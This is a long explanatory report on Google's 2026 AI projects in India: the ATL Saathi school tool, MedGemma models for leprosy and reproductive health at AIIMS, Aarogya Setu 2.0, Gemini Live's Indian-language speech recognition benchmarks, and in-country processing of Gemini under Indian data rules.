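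ATL Saathi needs little data about children because only teachers use it. A teacher could still type in a student's name or describe a learning difficulty, and Google's launch posts don't explain how the company would store or use such details. The student assistant would raise harder questions, since most grade 6 students, the youngest in the tinkering labs, are about 11. The Lucknow maths trial excluded children under 13 because they could not use Gemini, but the later science trial accepts them from age 10 with a parent's written consent.

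Similar concerns led parents and students in the United States to file a class action against Google and Google DeepMind on 1 December 2026. They asked a federal court in Texas to make Google disable the AI features in its education products. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a statement from lawyers for the plaintiffs, alleges psychological, educational, economic and privacy harms. Google replied that its tools are "designed to support classroom learning – not maximize screen time or engagement", according to Hindustan Times' *Google faces lawsuit over AI in schools* (2026). The suit covers American students, so it would not directly change anything in India.

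Google had already said in November that Gemini and related products would stay off for school students until an administrator turned them on, a change it expected to make in early 2027. But Rojas (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* that a school that blocks the AI tools will also lose Google Search on its students' accounts. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) notes that students, teachers and parents protested against the policy outside a Google office in Chicago on 11 November.

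The dispute shows the risk of relying on one supplier, which can change its terms after schools have come to depend on its product. ATL Saathi uses Google's software both to organise the curriculum and to write the projects. The Mission's director, Deepak Bagla, describes the tool as a support that frees teachers to concentrate on their students. The Mission has other partners, including Intel, IBM, Amazon's cloud business and Meta, and its curriculum is older than the tool. If the Mission keeps its own copies of the modules and the best project plans, it could move them to another model later.

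Teachers would also depend less on any one product if they could judge AI output themselves. The Indian government has a separate programme for this through Bodhan AI at IIT Madras. It aims to train more than a million schoolteachers by 2027, as Shukla (2026) reported in *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI to help train 1 million school teachers*. Its pilot in government schools was due to begin in September.

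## Medical models for leprosy and reproductive health at AIIMS

Leprosy is a curable bacterial infection that often begins with a pale or reddish patch of partly numb skin. Without early treatment it can damage the nerves and disable the hands and feet. India has more than half of the world's new cases, but a village health worker may go years without seeing one. In July 2026 Google said AIIMS researchers were using MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, to develop one model for leprosy and another for sexual and reproductive health. Patients and health workers would enter pictures and text and get help identifying and managing a condition.

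Google didn't disclose how many patients the data covers, how the models are designed or how accurate they are. It also didn't name the reproductive health conditions involved. AIIMS plans to share the finished models with Indian developers, but according to Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils AI Initiatives Across Education & Health At I/O Connect India* (2026), Google disclosed no details of access or timing.

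### Earlier AIIMS projects

AIIMS worked on AI for skin disease before MedGemma existed. In May 2022 it launched DermaAId, a smartphone app made with the start-up Nurithm Labs that needed only a one-megapixel camera. ThePrint's *AI-driven app to help diagnose skin diseases launched by AIIMS, Nurithm Labs* quotes Somesh Gupta, a professor of dermatology at AIIMS, who described it as a decision-support tool for general practitioners.

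In December 2025, Google announced $400,000 for collaborations to build Indian health models with MedGemma. According to Google's *Powering India's AI Progress*, the company Ajna Lens would first work with AIIMS doctors on dermatology and outpatient triage, which means deciding how urgently patients need care and which department should see them. For example, a man whose foot is numb from leprosy might queue for an orthopaedic surgeon when he should see a dermatologist, because dermatologists usually treat leprosy in India.

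By July Google was calling the two applications "successful" and showing pictures of IndusDerma, the one for skin. Free Press Journal wrote that AIIMS had already deployed both applications. In December, however, AIIMS was still developing and evaluating its tools for triage and skin screening, according to *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The accounts are compatible if doctors are trying out a prototype while engineers improve it. Google didn't explain what "successful" meant, and it gave no figure for how often IndusDerma names the right disease or the triage tool picks the right department.

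ThePrint reported that AIIMS was also working with the non-profit Wadhwani AI on AI to diagnose several diseases, including leprosy and sexually transmitted infections. An AIIMS tool for leprosy is therefore not necessarily built on Google's model.

### How MedGemma handles a picture

MedGemma joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder, a neural network with 400 million weights, turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 tokens, which the language model processes together with the tokens of the user's question. If a nurse sends a photograph of a forearm and asks what a patch on it might be, the model can draw on both the photograph and her question.

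An encoder trained on everyday pictures can tell a dog from a cat but may produce almost the same numbers for two different rashes. Google therefore trained the encoder further on more than 33 million medical images paired with text, according to *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). About 98% of these images were small pieces of microscope slides, and only about 53,000 showed skin. Google limited medical images to 2% of the training mix so that the encoder would keep its general abilities.

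Google then trained the language model to work with the changed encoder, this time with medical images as 10% of the training mix. In the final stage, Google trained the model to imitate a larger model's answers, a method called distillation, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. The text for this stage included 182,806 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, though practice on exam questions is not equivalent to experience with Indian patients.

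The first MedGemma collection, from July 2025, had a model for images and text with 4 billion weights and larger models with 27 billion. In January 2026, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced an update that extended the smaller model to three-dimensional scans. Google also added more than 600,000 chest X-rays from a large Indian hospital system to the training data. It names no Indian source for the new skin images, which included records from Japan and a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions.

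*Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the newest version on 3 December 2026. The larger model has about 26 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computing needed. The smaller model can run on a phone. MedGemma 2 can also work as part of an agent that searches a patient's records, writes code to calculate a medical score and cites passages from a hospital's guidelines. It came too late for the work Google described in July, but AIIMS could move its projects to the new version.

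### Strong on eyes, weaker on skin

Google tested MedGemma's knowledge of skin disease with photographs of 1,996 American patients, who had 136 different conditions among them. For each photograph, the model had to choose the right condition from four options, so random guessing would be correct about 25% of the time.

| Model | Google's report | Correct on the skin test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | July 2025 | 52.5% |
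| MedGemma 1, 4 billion weights | July 2025 | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 81.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4 billion weights | April 2026 | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 | 84.0% |

MedGemma did much better than the ordinary Gemma of the same size, so medical training clearly helped, but Google's large general-purpose models did better still. The test was also easier than diagnosis in a clinic, because Google picked the three wrong options at random from the other conditions. Leprosy is easier to tell from acne, a wart or a burn than from vitiligo or a fungal infection, which can look much more like it. Few if any of the patients are likely to have had leprosy, which is very rare in the United States.

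MedGemma's advantage is larger in some other fields. In grading diabetic damage from photographs of the retina, MedGemma 1.5 was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 63.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The update also lowered some scores, including one on a set of questions about radiology images, which fell from 72.3 to 59.8. A hospital that upgrades its model would have to repeat its own tests, even if the new version is better on average.

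The first version has now gone through peer review. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine in October, reports that the model improved on ordinary Gemma 3 by 15.5 to 18.1% in classifying chest X-rays on tasks kept out of training.

The small MedGemma 2 model scored 82.3% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, up from its predecessor's 69.1% (Redacción Médica, *MedGemma 2*, 2026). The larger model completed 86.3% of the tasks in MedAgentBench, which involve searching records and placing orders, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary Gemma 4 of the same size. It got 72.8% of medical calculations right. None of these tests used photographs of skin. Yesil, a physician, points out in *MedGemma 2 Brings Tool-Use to Health AI* (2026) that success in an artificial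 test environment doesn't prove a benefit in patient care.

### Why a hospital might download a model

If Gemini is better at recognising skin disease, AIIMS needs another reason to choose MedGemma. One is privacy, since a hospital can run the smaller model on its own computers and doesn't have to send patients' data to a cloud service, as heise online's *AI Models for Medicine* explains. Another is that the hospital can fine-tune the weights on its own cases and keep the result. *MedGemma* (Golden and Pilgrim, 2025) likewise presents Google's open health models as starting points for developers' own research and applications.

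A downloaded model also stays the same until the hospital changes it. This matters because test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose AIIMS spends a year testing a leprosy model in ten clinics. If the model ran on a company's servers and the company withdrew that version, AIIMS would have to test the replacement.

The phone version matters most for places without a reliable connection. Uncompressed, the small MedGemma 2 needs about 18 gigabytes of memory. Compression reduces this to 4 or 5 gigabytes by storing most weights less precisely. The compressed model produces about 18 tokens a second on a recent Google phone, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*. Google hasn't published accuracy scores for the compressed version, so a team planning to use it would have to test that exact version. Google ran its speed tests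 on expensive flagship phones, but a rural health worker is more likely to have a cheap one.

With this control, the hospital takes on work that a cloud company would otherwise do. It needs suitable computers and engineers who can keep them secure, and it has to find the model's mistakes itself. AIIMS can probably manage this with a partner, but a district hospital may not be able to.

### From patients to a tested model

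Google's announcement doesn't describe how AIIMS is building the leprosy model. In a sound project, the developers would first decide who will use the model and what happens after a positive result. For example, a health worker could photograph any suspicious skin patch and use the software to help decide whether to send the patient to a doctor. Helping with referrals is a more modest aim than diagnosis and is easier to test.

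The team would then collect photographs, with patients' consent, of leprosy and of the diseases that people confuse with it. Doctors should label each case by examining the patient. They can test whether the patient feels a light touch on the skin patch, check for thickened nerves and, if necessary, examine a skin sample under a microscope. If they labelled cases from the photographs alone, the model would learn their mistakes.

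Symptoms that a camera can't record may be as useful as the picture in diagnosing leprosy. *Reimagining leprosy elimination with AI analysis* (Barbieri et al., 2022) used 1,229 skin images and clinical records from 222 patients at a Brazilian referral centre. Loss of the ability to feel heat and cold in the skin was the best clue to leprosy, while itching made leprosy less likely. One of the study's models classified 90% of cases correctly, but the sample was small, and a specialist centre in Brazil sees a very different mix of patients from an Indian village clinic. The result supports AIIMS's plan to use text as well as images, provided that someone tests the patient's sensation and enters the result.

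Google's *How Visilant is expanding access to eye care for India* describes a project in which health workers photograph the outside of the eye with a smartphone system, measure eyesight and record symptoms. A fine-tuned MedGemma analyses all three and writes a triage report. A leprosy tool could work similarly, with a touch test in place of the eyesight test.

The training photographs should also include the full range of Indian skin tones. Inflammation that looks red on light skin may look brown or purple on dark skin, and a pale patch looks different depending on the skin around it. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) tested three models on 656 images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The models did worse on dark skin, but fine-tuning them on the varied images closed the gap. That is encouraging for AIIMS, although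 the task was to separate harmless from cancerous growths, not to detect leprosy.

Suitable Indian data is starting to appear. In *DermaCon-IN*, Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues (2025) released 5,450 clinical images from 2,993 Indian patients because existing collections did not reflect regional diseases and the variation in skin tones. The collection averages almost two images per patient, so anyone who uses it has to keep all of a person's images in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the model may recognise a patient's tattoo or the clinic's green curtain from a training photograph and give the right diagnosis without detecting signs of the disease.

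Once the data is divided, engineers can fine-tune MedGemma using the LoRA method that Google teaches in its free course. They should also try a simpler design, in which a small classifier computes only a probability of leprosy directly from the encoder's output. Google acknowledges in its report on the first MedGemma that asking for a written answer may not give the best classification performance. A written answer is more useful when a health worker wants to ask a follow-up question.

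The final test should use patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, with separate results for early and advanced disease, different skin tones and different types of phone. The team could then run the software in ordinary clinics without showing the results to staff, and compare its advice with the doctors' diagnoses before letting it influence care. Google's report on MedGemma 1.5 says the model is not meant for deployment without clinical fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model that scores well would still need to go through these steps.

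### How many positive results would be right?

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Suppose a leprosy model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% (illustrative figures, not from AIIMS).

In a skin clinic where 1% of patients have leprosy, 10,000 patients would include 100 with the disease. The model would flag 90 of them and miss 10. It would also flag 5% of the 9,900 others, which is 495 people. The share of positive results that are correct is therefore:

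90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15.4%

About 15% of the people flagged would have leprosy. That could still be useful, because a doctor would have to examine 585 people carefully instead of 10,000.

The same model would be almost useless for screening the whole population because leprosy is so rare. India's health ministry put its prevalence at 57 per million people in March 2025.

| | Skin clinic | General population |
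|---|---|---|
| People screened | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People with leprosy | 100 | 57 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 51 |
| Missed | 10 | 6 |
| Wrongly flagged | 495 | about 50,000 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 15% | 0.1% |

Now only about one positive result in a thousand would be correct. Doctors would have to examine 50,000 people to find 51 patients, and many of the others would spend some days afraid they had a disease that still carries heavy stigma. For 15% of positive results to be correct in this setting, with the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.97%.

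The official figure covers registered patients, most of whom already know they have leprosy, while screening is meant to find undiagnosed cases. The number of these is uncertain and varies by district. But even at ten times the national rate, only about 1% of positive results would be correct. The tool would make more sense for people who already have a suspicious patch, or for patients' families, who are at greater risk.

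A second check would reduce the number of wrong referrals. Suppose a health worker tests the flagged patients for loss of feeling, and this test catches 90% of those with leprosy and wrongly keeps 5% of the rest. In the skin clinic, 81 people with leprosy and about 25 without it would remain, so 77% of the final referrals would be correct. However, the two steps together would miss 19 of the 100 patients with leprosy, instead of 10. The example also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because early leprosy can be hard to detect by sight or by testing for loss of feeling.

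### Private photographs and questions

The model for sexual and reproductive health would need much more sensitive data. A useful tool for sexually transmitted infections might need photographs of genital sores, and one for reproductive health might need information about missed periods, contraception or an earlier abortion. Running the model on a phone avoids sending this data to a cloud service, but a husband or mother-in-law could still open the app on a shared family phone, so the software should be able to work without saving a history.

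India has specific confidentiality rules for some of this information, in addition to its general data-protection law. Under the Medical Termination of Pregnancy Act, a doctor can go to prison for up to a year for telling someone without legal authority the identity of a woman who has had an abortion. A 2017 law restricts the disclosure of a person's HIV status.

The rules for teenagers are harder to build into software. Indian law treats sex with anyone under 18 as an offence and requires people who know of it to report it. In 2022 the Supreme Court allowed doctors to leave a minor's name out of the report when she seeks an abortion, if she and her guardian ask them to. A developer would have to decide what an app should do when a 16-year-old types that her period is late. She may not ask at all if her message could lead to a police report, but an app that ignores her age could overlook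 abuse.

AIIMS's plan to release its models also creates a privacy risk, because language models can memorise parts of their training data. Removing names is not enough to hide a patient's identity if a clinical note describes an unusual case in a small town. Before releasing the weights, AIIMS should check whether the model can be made to reproduce passages from patients' records. It could also release a model trained only on data that patients had agreed to share for that purpose.

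### Who has to approve it

India regulates medical software according to what its maker intends it to do. Since April 2020, the Medical Devices Rules have covered software meant for diagnosis or treatment. The rules divide devices into four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). State authorities license the manufacture of devices in classes A and B, while the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, the national regulator for drugs and devices, handles classes C and D and oversees the system. Licensing became compulsory for classes A and B in October 2022 and for C and D a year later.

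Under these rules, a general-purpose model for developers has a different status from an app that tells a patient she may have leprosy. The app's class would depend on its stated purpose and the harm a wrong answer could do. The regulator published draft guidance on medical software in October 2025, which should make this easier to judge. The Indian Council of Medical Research issued ethical guidelines for AI in health care in 2023, but they are meant for researchers and developers and do not replace a licence.

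The Decoder reported that Google's terms for MedGemma 1.5 require approval as a medical device before anyone uses the weights for direct diagnosis or treatment. Developers must also pass these restrictions on to third parties, so if AIIMS releases a fine-tuned version, those who download it would presumably inherit them. Google accepts no liability for what the model produces. A start-up that turns the AIIMS model into an app would have to prove that its own product is safe, even though Google and AIIMS had worked on the underlying model.

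### Health records in Aarogya Setu 2.0

Google's open models may reach many more Indians through a government app that organises medical records. The National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme and its digital health programme, used Gemma 4 and Google's Medical Data Toolkit to build the app, Aarogya Setu 2.0. The original Aarogya Setu, released in April 2020, was a Covid-19 contact-tracing app that privacy campaigners criticised for collecting location data.

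Patients often have prescriptions, scans and blood tests from several clinics, each with a different layout. The new Aarogya Setu 2.0 app takes text and images of such reports and combines them into a digital health profile, according to Indian Pharma Post's *NHA integrates Google’s Gemma 4 AI into Aarogya Setu 2.0* (2026). India Med Today's *Google’s Gemma 4 to Power New Aarogya Setu 2.0 Health App* reports that Gemma 4 identifies the type of record and extracts the important clinical information. The standard format is meant to let different health services use the same record.

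For a blood test, this means finding the test's name, result, unit and date, and putting each in the right field. If the software reads a blood sugar of 280 as 230, the record is wrong but still shows a problem. If it misses a decimal point in a drug dose, or adds a father's report to his son's profile, a doctor who trusts the record could give dangerous treatment.

Google's July post gives no error rate for the app, and Indian Pharma Post and India Med Today relay Google's account. Google's tests of MedGemma 1.5, a different model, show how much the accuracy of such software can vary. Google scored the extraction of values from laboratory reports out of 100, with both missed and wrong values lowering the score. MedGemma 1.5 scored 91 on one collection of reports, 71 on a second and 64 on a third. The much larger Gemini 3 Pro ranged from 81 to 93. The Health Authority could publish similar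 results for Indian records, including handwritten prescriptions and reports in languages other than English. Until then, the safest design would show each extracted value beside the original document and ask the patient to confirm it.

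## Gemini Live in more than 25 Indian languages

Gemini Live lets people hold spoken conversations with the assistant in the Gemini app. Google introduced it in English in 2024. Walter, in *New in Gemini*, then announced its expansion to more than 40 languages on Android phones. The nine Indian languages among them were Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu (Shaik, 2024, *Gemini Live AI assistant now supports a lot more languages*).

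In July 2026 Google expanded Gemini Live to more than 25 Indian languages and dialects, for both voice and text. The announcement named Sanskrit, Bhojpuri and Maithili but gave no full list.

The nine Indian languages that Gemini Live supported in 2024 were the first languages of about 86% of Indians in the 2011 census. That figure counts Bhojpuri, with about 51 million speakers, as a form of Hindi. Maithili had nearly 14 million speakers, but only about 25,000 people gave Sanskrit as their first language. Most people who try Sanskrit in Gemini Live will therefore probably be students or enthusiasts.

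Gemini Live still lacks many Indian languages. The census identified 1,369 mother tongues and grouped those with more than 10,000 speakers into 121 languages (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, *VAANI*, 2026). When Gemini worked in only nine Indian languages, Manish Gupta of Google DeepMind said his colleagues were working towards more than a hundred (Outlook Business, *Gemini Being Trained to Understand Over 100 Indian Languages*).

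### Two ways to build a voice assistant

A farmer might ask in Hindi, "gehun mein khaad kab daalein" ("when should I put fertiliser on the wheat?"). An older voice assistant runs three programs in sequence to respond. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. If these steps take 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 seconds, the farmer waits 1.3 seconds. Engineers can shorten the wait by starting each step before the previous one has finished.

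Mistakes at one stage also carry over to the next. If the recogniser writes "khaat" (cot) instead of "khaad" (fertiliser) in a question about wheat, the language model may still work out what the farmer meant. But if the recogniser confuses the names of two pesticides, the question still makes sense, and the farmer gets a fluent answer about the wrong chemical.

The newer design uses one model that takes in sound and produces sound. It can use the farmer's tone and hesitation, which a transcript leaves out, and it doesn't have to choose a spelling for each word before working out the answer. It can still get words wrong, and its mistakes are harder to trace. With a chain, a developer can read the transcript, find the wrong word and replace only the recogniser, perhaps with one that handles Bhojpuri better.

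Gemini Live seems to use the newer design. When the first nine languages arrived, Google's *Bringing AI to every Indian across our products* described Gemini as "natively multimodal", with audio among its inputs. A similar voice feature in Search uses Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google's *Search Live comes to more Indian languages* (2026) calls an "audio and voice model" that is "inherently multilingual". Neither post describes the design in detail.

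The delay has since fallen. On 2 December 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Live, which starts to answer in 0.39 seconds, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026). Google says this is more than three times as fast as September's Gemini 3.8 Live, which implies that the older model took at least about 1.2 seconds. The new model also brings voices with Indian accents to the Gemini app. Two weeks earlier, *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) announced 66 regional voices for various countries. A familiar accent may make the assistant more pleasant to listen to, but it doesn't help the assistant understand the user.

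### Counting wrong words

Researchers usually measure that understanding by word error rate (WER). They compare the software's transcript with a person's and count the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). They then divide by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose the recogniser turns the farmer's five words into "haan gehun mein khaat daalein". It has inserted "haan" (yes), perhaps from someone talking nearby, replaced "khaad" with "khaat" (cot), and dropped "kab" (when). The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 60%, and the question has become an instruction to put a cot in the wheat. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words. In *SraVaani 1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 103.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on Manipuri.

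The measure counts every word equally, although a mistake in the name of a pesticide matters more to a farmer than a mistake in "please". *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) therefore adds a version that gives more weight to farming terms. On the unweighted measure, the best results for the paper's recordings were 16.2% for Hindi and 35.1% for Odia.

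Spelling is another difficulty, because many Indian words have several acceptable written forms. For *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026), three people separately transcribed each of 5,050 Hindi recordings. Even with punctuation removed, their versions differed for about three-quarters of the recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 19.0% against the most favourable single set of transcripts, but 12.3% when a word counted as correct if it matched any of the three. Under the same rule, the transcribers had an error rate of 6.6% against one another. Spelling therefore explained much of the apparent gap between the model and people, but the model still made more mistakes.

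### Why Indian speech is hard to recognise

A speech recogniser learns mainly from transcribed recordings, and many Indian languages have very few. SraVaani combined 24 public collections into a training set with 3,615 hours of Hindi, 1,247 of Bhojpuri and 1,048 of Maithili. About two dozen of its 65 languages and dialects had less than one hour each.

Speech also varies a lot within a single named language. For the VAANI paper, Pulikodan and colleagues trained separate Hindi recognisers on speech from different states, and each tended to work better in nearby states than in distant ones. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with people who had moved. They recorded unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages, and even the better systems got 55 to 65% of words wrong for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, who were living in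 Tamil Nadu in the far south.

Many Indians also switch languages within a sentence. "Kal meeting cancel ho gayi" ("the meeting got cancelled yesterday") is ordinary Hindi with two English words. A recogniser may transcribe "cancel" as a similar-sounding Hindi word. All ten systems in the Vaani Hindi benchmark did worse on such English words than on Hindi ones, though the gap varied widely. Google's Chirp 3, a dedicated speech recogniser, substituted a wrong word for 10.2% of Hindi words and 12.8% of English ones. For Shrutam, an open model built for Hindi, the figures were 12.8% and 28.3%.

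Since June 2026, the Gemini app's voice typing, which is separate from Gemini Live, has accepted speech that mixes Hindi and English. In an informal trial, an Android Authority reporter found that it understood the mixed speech properly.

### Project Vaani

Google's main effort to address the shortage of recordings is Project Vaani, which it funds and started in 2022 with IISc and the institute's technology park, ARTPARK. The project selects districts first, then records the languages spoken there. Coordinators travel around each district and recruit at least 800 residents aged 20 to 70, with equal numbers of men and women. Each person describes photographs shown in a phone app, speaking the language they use at home, for no more than 15 minutes in total.

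Pictures suit people who can't read and languages that have no usual written form. Describing them also produces more natural speech than reading sentences aloud. The project records each language under the name its speaker gives it, such as Angika or "Nalgonda style Telugu", according to *Our Languages, Our Data*, an article in IISc's magazine Kernel. But the recordings probably contain few questions or requests, because speakers are describing photographs rather than asking an assistant for help.

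| | Collected in two phases | Original goal | Share of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | 165 | 773 | 21% |
| Speakers | 158,441 | about 1 million | 16% |
| Hours of speech | 31,255 | 150,000 | 21% |
| Hours transcribed | 2,043 | 15,000 | 14% |

The goals are those set out in Hugging Face's *HuggingFace, IISc partner to supercharge model building on India's diverse languages*. Google says the open datasets cover 109 Indian languages, while the figure in the VAANI paper is 105. Both figures are far higher than the 23 languages in the next broadest open collection, but most of the recordings are in a few big languages.

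Anyone can download the Vaani data and use it, even commercially, if they credit the source. Google presents Vaani as part of the research behind its language expansion but hasn't said how much of the data went into Gemini Live.

Researchers at IISc and ARTPARK, with Google's support, used Vaani recordings to train a model called SraVaani. They began with recordings that had no transcripts. The software hid parts of each recording, and the model learned to pick the missing piece from a set of candidates. It then learned to match spoken descriptions with the photographs that had prompted them. Only the last stage needed transcripts. SraVaani covers 65 languages and dialects, including 44 that none of the three rival systems in the comparison officially supported.

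### How well Gemini recognises Indian languages

The broadest outside test is Voice of India, which used 536 hours of speech from more than 36,000 people and allowed for different spellings. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro with two Indian systems, Sarvam Audio and IndicConformer, and lists how many first-language speakers each language had in the 2011 census.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Gemini 3 Pro | Sarvam Audio | IndicConformer |
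|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528, including Bhojpuri | 6.0% | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| Bengali | 97 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 10.7% |
| Tamil | 69 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 19.9% |
| Bhojpuri | 51 | 18.4% | 20.9% | 35.4% |
| Malayalam | 35 | 21.7% | 18.9% | 26.0% |
| Assamese | 15 | 20.1% | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| Maithili | 14 | 25.6% | 24.8% | 24.7% |

Gemini got about 6% of Hindi words wrong, but about 25% in Maithili. Bhogale and colleagues mention 20% as a common threshold for practical use, which would put Gemini just under the limit in Bhojpuri and over it in Maithili. Sarvam had the lowest error rate in most of the 15 languages, while Gemini was best in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. IndicConformer had a tiny lead in Maithili, but this may not mean much because the researchers used it to draft the Maithili transcripts, which people then corrected.

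Gemini 3 Pro's error rate also varied with call quality, averaging 13.4% on the clearest quarter of the recordings and 23.4% on the worst. Someone using a cheap phone in a noisy market could therefore have a much worse experience than the language averages suggest.

Voice of India didn't include Sanskrit, but the SraVaani researchers tested models on about three hours of Sanskrit speech. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro, had an error rate of 36.1%, compared with 30.3% for IndicConformer and 57.4% for Sarvam's Saaras v3.

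The results for one model can vary greatly between tests. Gemini 3 Flash scored 30.8% on Maithili in Voice of India but 50.0% in the SraVaani comparison, which used different recordings and stricter spelling rules. SraVaani scored 27.5% on Maithili in that comparison, but it had an advantage because some of the test recordings came from the same collections as its training data. The testers also have ties to the systems they test. Some of the Voice of India researchers work at IIT Madras, where AI4Bharat, which made IndicConformer, is based. Google supports Vaani.

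All these tests used Gemini models to transcribe recordings. None tested Gemini Live, and all came out before Gemini 4 Live.

### Indian alternatives

Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, sells speech recognition for the 22 languages that the Indian constitution lists as official. AI4Bharat's open-weight IndicConformer covers the same 22. SraVaani is also open and covers many smaller languages, but Pulikodan and colleagues warn that it may not be accurate enough for commercial use in many of them. SraVaani sometimes misidentifies the language and writes the transcript in the wrong script.

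TelecomLive's *Under Bhashini, IISc to open source 16,000 hours of speech data* describes Bhashini, a government programme, as the IT ministry's flagship effort in AI for Indian languages. Vaani's first large release came under this programme. IISc says another of its projects aims to collect more than 11,000 hours of speech about farming and finance in nine languages to support the ministry's translation programme.

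Gemini Live is a complete voice assistant, whereas the Indian recognisers only turn speech into text. A developer who uses one has to add a language model and a synthetic voice, and running the three in sequence adds delay, but the developer can choose the best recogniser for each place. Judging by the Voice of India figures, a helpline in Assam would do better with Sarvam or IndicConformer than with Gemini 3 Pro, while one for Bhojpuri speakers would do better with Gemini.

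### What "support" can mean

Google says Gemini Live can "converse naturally" in the new languages. Word error rates measure only how accurately the assistant recognizes speech. A Bhojpuri speaker also needs it to reply in Bhojpuri without switching to Hindi, pronounce the words properly, and give advice as accurate as a Hindi speaker would get. Google has published no results on any of these for the languages it added in July. A fair test would have people in several districts ask the same questions in Hindi and in their home language, and compare how often the answers were correct and useful.

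The averages also leave out some of the people who might gain most from speaking instead of typing. Vaani recorded nobody under 20 or over 70, so its data can't show how well a recogniser transcribes children or very old people. Voice systems often fail for people whose speech is affected by a disability. Project Vaani's *Vaani Atypical Speech Corpus* describes an early collection of such speech in Indian languages, which the project is building with Google's Project Euphonia.

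## Running Gemini inside India

In July 2026 Google offered two ways to run Gemini inside India for organisations, such as banks, that need to know where and on which computers their customers' records will be processed. They could have Gemini 3.5 Flash process their data in Google's own Indian data centres, or run Gemini on equipment in an Indian data centre with no connection to the internet. Google described the first option as part of a commitment to India's "digital sovereignty".

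### One query, three routes

Suppose Mrs Iyer complains to a bank in Mumbai because her ₹48,000 payment to a furniture shop went through twice. A clerk asks Gemini to find both payments and draft a reply. The bank's software sends the model the clerk's request along with two pages of Mrs Iyer's transactions.

If the bank has arranged only for storage in India, her account history and the saved conversation are kept on disks in Mumbai. But a model can only work on text in its own computer's memory, so her question and transactions are sent to wherever the model is running, perhaps Singapore or Iowa. Encryption protects them on the way, but the receiving computer normally has to decrypt them. Google Cloud, Google's computing rental business, warns that it may process requests to its "global" endpoint (the internet address that receives them) anywhere in the world. A bank could therefore truthfully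 tell customers that it stores their data in India while routinely sending their details abroad for processing.

Under the July commitment for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the software sends the same text to an Indian endpoint, and chips in India process it. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash ran from Google's centres in Mumbai and Delhi, according to Telecom Live's *Google brings Gemini 2.5 flash to India with local processing* (2025). Google still owns and operates the machines that process Mrs Iyer's transactions.

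With the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, her transactions travel only over the bank's internal network, to servers in its own building or a partner's data centre. Google has no connection to those servers and never receives the question or the answer.

Google also sells a "connected" version of Distributed Cloud. Like the air-gapped version, it keeps the question on the bank's premises, but it has to stay in contact with Google. According to Google Cloud's technical guide, if the link fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until the connection is restored. A bank therefore couldn't rely on this version to keep its AI running through a longer internet failure.

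### What Indian rules require

Indian law is less strict about location than the sales material for these products suggests.

| Rule | Storage in India | Processing in India |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Not required | Not required, but the government can restrict transfers to countries it names |
| Rules under the Act, 2025 | Only for data the government specifies, held by organisations it designates | Same |
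| Reserve Bank circular on payment data, 2018 | Required | Not required |
| Securities regulator's cloud framework, 2023 | Required | Required |
| IT ministry's terms for government cloud services | Required | Approved services run from audited Indian data centres |

Under the data protection Act, the bank could send Mrs Iyer's name and address to Singapore as long as it met its other duties, such as keeping them secure. The 2025 rules add a possible exception for "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that the government designates because they hold a lot of personal data or especially sensitive data. A committee can recommend types of data that these organisations must keep in India. As published in November 2025, the rules gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties.

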